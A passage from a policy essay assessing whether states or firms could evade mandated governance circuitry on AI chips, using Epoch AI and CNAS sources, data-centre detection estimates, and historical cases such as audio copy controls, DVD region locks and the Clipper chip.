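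All these checks start from a list of chips sold. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the chips may have gone to China. But investigators could see the gap only because they knew how many processors Megaspeed had bought.

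A secretly manufactured chip leaves no such gap, because nobody expects it to reply. An owner who wants to stay hidden may value the chip's absence from the register more than its lack of governance circuitry.

### A state building for its own use

A state that makes chips for its own use outside any treaty faces no checks and breaks no rules. China doesn't even prohibit the resale of smuggled processors, as Epoch AI points out, so the legal risk falls on people who handle the chips elsewhere.

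As with Huawei and SMIC, there is no required circuitry to remove, so a cheap respin makes no difference. The state is limited by how many good chips it can make. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* compares the 200,000 Ascend 910B processors that Huawei reportedly made in 2024 with roughly one million Nvidia processors legally delivered to China that year. Some of Huawei's 200,000 probably contained the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, so that figure overstates what China could produce alone. Chinese capacity has grown since 2024.

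A mandate could still give a state a stronger reason to subsidise domestic processors, if its companies depend on imported ones that a foreign regulator can switch off. CNAS similarly criticised export controls for giving foreign firms an incentive to remove American companies from their supply chains, but argued that well-designed mechanisms would reduce this incentive by allowing narrower controls. That is plausible for location checks, which leave the owner in charge of the chip, but less so for operating licences, which would give a foreign government the kind of control that buyers fear most.

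### Hiding chips from a treaty partner

A state that has joined a treaty does face checks, from inspectors and from other countries' intelligence agencies. If they catch it breaking the treaty, the likely consequences are sanctions, a hostile response or the collapse of the agreement. These could be enormous, but they depend on what the other parties are willing to do, and the state may gamble that they will protest rather than risk a crisis.

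Baker and colleagues distinguish checking known data centres from confirming that no hidden ones exist. On-chip mechanisms are useful mainly for the first task, because the operators of a hidden data centre don't have to respond to verification requests, whatever circuits their chips have.

A large fleet of chips is harder to hide, partly because of the power it draws. Ansari lists power monitoring and infrared imaging among the methods for finding undeclared data centres. At the 350 watts per H100 used earlier, 100,000 of them draw 35 megawatts, not counting cooling, networking and the rest of the servers. If 28nm chips need 6.6 times as much energy for the same work, an equivalent fleet draws about 230 megawatts, as much as a small city. Using an older node for its cheaper masks would therefore make the fleet much easier to detect.

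But a state could spread the fleet over many sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume, to be safe, that developers will learn to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so monitoring would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. If the fleet were split into twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each, the chips at each site would draw 1.75 megawatts. Doing the same work with 28nm chips would take almost 12 megawatts per site, which is harder to hide but well within the range of an ordinary factory.

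Heat and power also don't show what a building is being used for. Ansari notes that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate. If investigators examined 10,000 industrial sites with a method that wrongly flags 2 per cent of them, they would get 200 false alarms, perhaps for one real data centre. An intelligence agency could work through that many sites, but inspectors could not do so under a treaty that allows ten surprise inspections a year.

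Because of these difficulties, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of trying to find secret data centres. They argue that the supply chain is narrow, while covert data centres may be hard to detect and may work together as a single data centre. Their advice suits advanced processors made in a handful of plants better than 28nm variants, which could come from dozens.

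The remaining evidence comes from people who know about the project. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If 200 people know about a project and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent. If each person's chance is 0.1 per cent, it falls to 18 per cent. A state that can punish informants' families may well keep each person's chance that low.

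Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. Satellites and intelligence work would show only the broad shape of another state's investments in computing and power, and learning the rest would require that state's cooperation. A small hidden fleet of chips would therefore be the most lasting problem.

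A cheap respin matters more to this maker than to the others. If the treaty requires operating licences, governed chips diverted to a secret site would eventually stop working, so the state would need processors without the licensing circuit. Even so, cheap masks would help a government only a little, because a secret factory and a loyal workforce would be much harder to arrange.

### Copy controls on recorders

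The low cost of leaving out a required feature is probably not enough to defeat a mandate. It did not defeat earlier mandates in consumer electronics, where omission cost almost nothing.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 made it illegal to import, manufacture or distribute a consumer digital audio recorder in the United States without the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. The system reads markings in the digital signal and lets the owner copy an original recording but not make a digital copy of that copy. Courts could award up to $2,500 for each non-compliant device.

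Makers of consumer tape and MiniDisc recorders generally complied, but people copied music on machines the Act didn't cover. The Act exempted professional machines, and its definition left out general-purpose computers. Computer CD burners, which didn't have to obey the markings, fell below $1,000 in 1995 and below $100 within about a decade. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act also didn't cover the Rio, a portable MP3 player that cost about $200 and took its music from a computer's hard drive.

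Congress tried again with analogue video in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which required new VHS recorders to respond to a copy-control method sold by Macrovision. Protected tapes carried false brightness signals, which caused a recorder's automatic gain control to spoil the copy. Most recorders already reacted this way, so the requirement, which took effect in 2000, mainly stopped manufacturers from changing the circuit. A recorder that ignored the signals would have cost little or nothing extra to make. But its maker risked damages of up to $2,500 on a machine that sold for about $100, and no large market in new non-compliant recorders seems to have developed.

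People could also get round the copy control in other ways. Used recorders remained legal. Some companies sold boxes that cleaned up the signal, and in 2006 a federal court ordered one of them, Sima Products, to stop. The requirement didn't cover digital recording devices. A bill introduced in 2005, when VHS was already disappearing, would have extended similar rules to them, but Congress didn't pass it.

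### Region locks and the Clipper chip

DVD region locks relied on a private contract. Film studios encrypted their discs, and player manufacturers needed a licence to get the keys for playing them. The licence required each player to refuse discs from other regions, so that studios could release films at different times and prices around the world.

The region was usually a setting in the DVD player's firmware, so manufacturers could produce a region-free model without new hardware. Shops in Britain and elsewhere sold such players openly. In 2000 American shops were selling one from Apex Digital for about $180, with a hidden menu that could turn off the region lock. Some studios responded with discs that checked the player's region and rejected machines set to accept all of them. But a player could report any region its owner chose, because the reply carried no cryptographic proof. Australia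 and New Zealand later excluded region locks from their laws against circumventing copy protection. The encryption keys gave studios a way to refuse service, but the studios used it poorly and had little government support.

The Clipper chip was never mandatory. The White House announced it in 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting government agencies recover the keys with legal authorisation. CNAS says it had a built-in back door and severe privacy and security vulnerabilities. The government adopted the system as a voluntary federal standard in 1994, bought several thousand telephone devices that used it, and offered easier export rules for products containing it.

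AT&T's Clipper device cost more than $1,000, while the encryption program PGP had been free since 1991, though it protected email rather than calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could encrypt with the chip without leaving the government a usable key. Few private customers had wanted the chip even before Blaze's finding, and the government had largely abandoned it by 1996.

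Omission was cheap in all four cases, but the results were very different. The video requirement mostly held for the machines it covered. The audio requirement held too, but stopped mattering when people moved to computers. Region locks failed in many countries, and hardly anyone adopted Clipper. The outcomes depended on the legal penalty, the definition of a covered device, and whether anyone refused to deal with products that didn't comply. Four cases can't prove a general rule, but they show that cheap omission doesn't by itself make a mandate fail.

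### How far a recorder resembles an AI processor

The audio case applies best to AI chips. A law that defines a governed chip by its transistor count or memory gives makers a reason to build something useful just outside the definition, as the Bureau of Industry and Security found with its early chip limits. The $2,500 penalty in the video case was 25 times the price of a video recorder but would be only 8 per cent of the price of a $30,000 processor, so a mandate for AI chips needs fines that rise with the value of the sale.

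In other ways, AI processors are easier to police. Millions of people bought recorders anonymously and used them at home, and the owner of a DVD player needed only discs after buying it. Large fleets of AI processors belong to relatively few organisations, which need power contracts, buildings, networking equipment and software support. Each supplier of these could ask for an attestation first.

Failure would have worse consequences with AI processors, though. Film studios lost little if one player in a hundred ignored its region code. If a treaty covered ten million AI processors and one in a hundred escaped it, someone would have 100,000 ungoverned processors, possibly all in one place. The consumer cases are therefore good evidence about whether ordinary companies will comply, but poor evidence about whether a single determined government will.

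### Who could escape a penalty

The fifth premise is that the variant's maker can sell it, or its owner can use it, without effective penalty. This is true today for an American firm selling at home, because no law requires the circuitry. It would become false if a mandate imposed fines tied to the value of the sale and set up a register that the firm doesn't control. A foreign maker would be in much the same position inside the regulated market but could sell freely elsewhere.

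The premise is partly true for buyers who can hide behind shell companies, as the smuggling figures show. These buyers are more likely to divert existing chips than to commission new ones, at least until licensing makes diverted chips useless.

The premise holds for a state outside any treaty, even if a mask set cost a billion dollars. For a treaty member, whether it holds depends on the size of the project. A fleet of chips large enough to compete at the frontier would be difficult to power and staff in secret for long, especially if the chips were made at 28nm. But a few thousand advanced processors in an ordinary industrial building could stay hidden for years.
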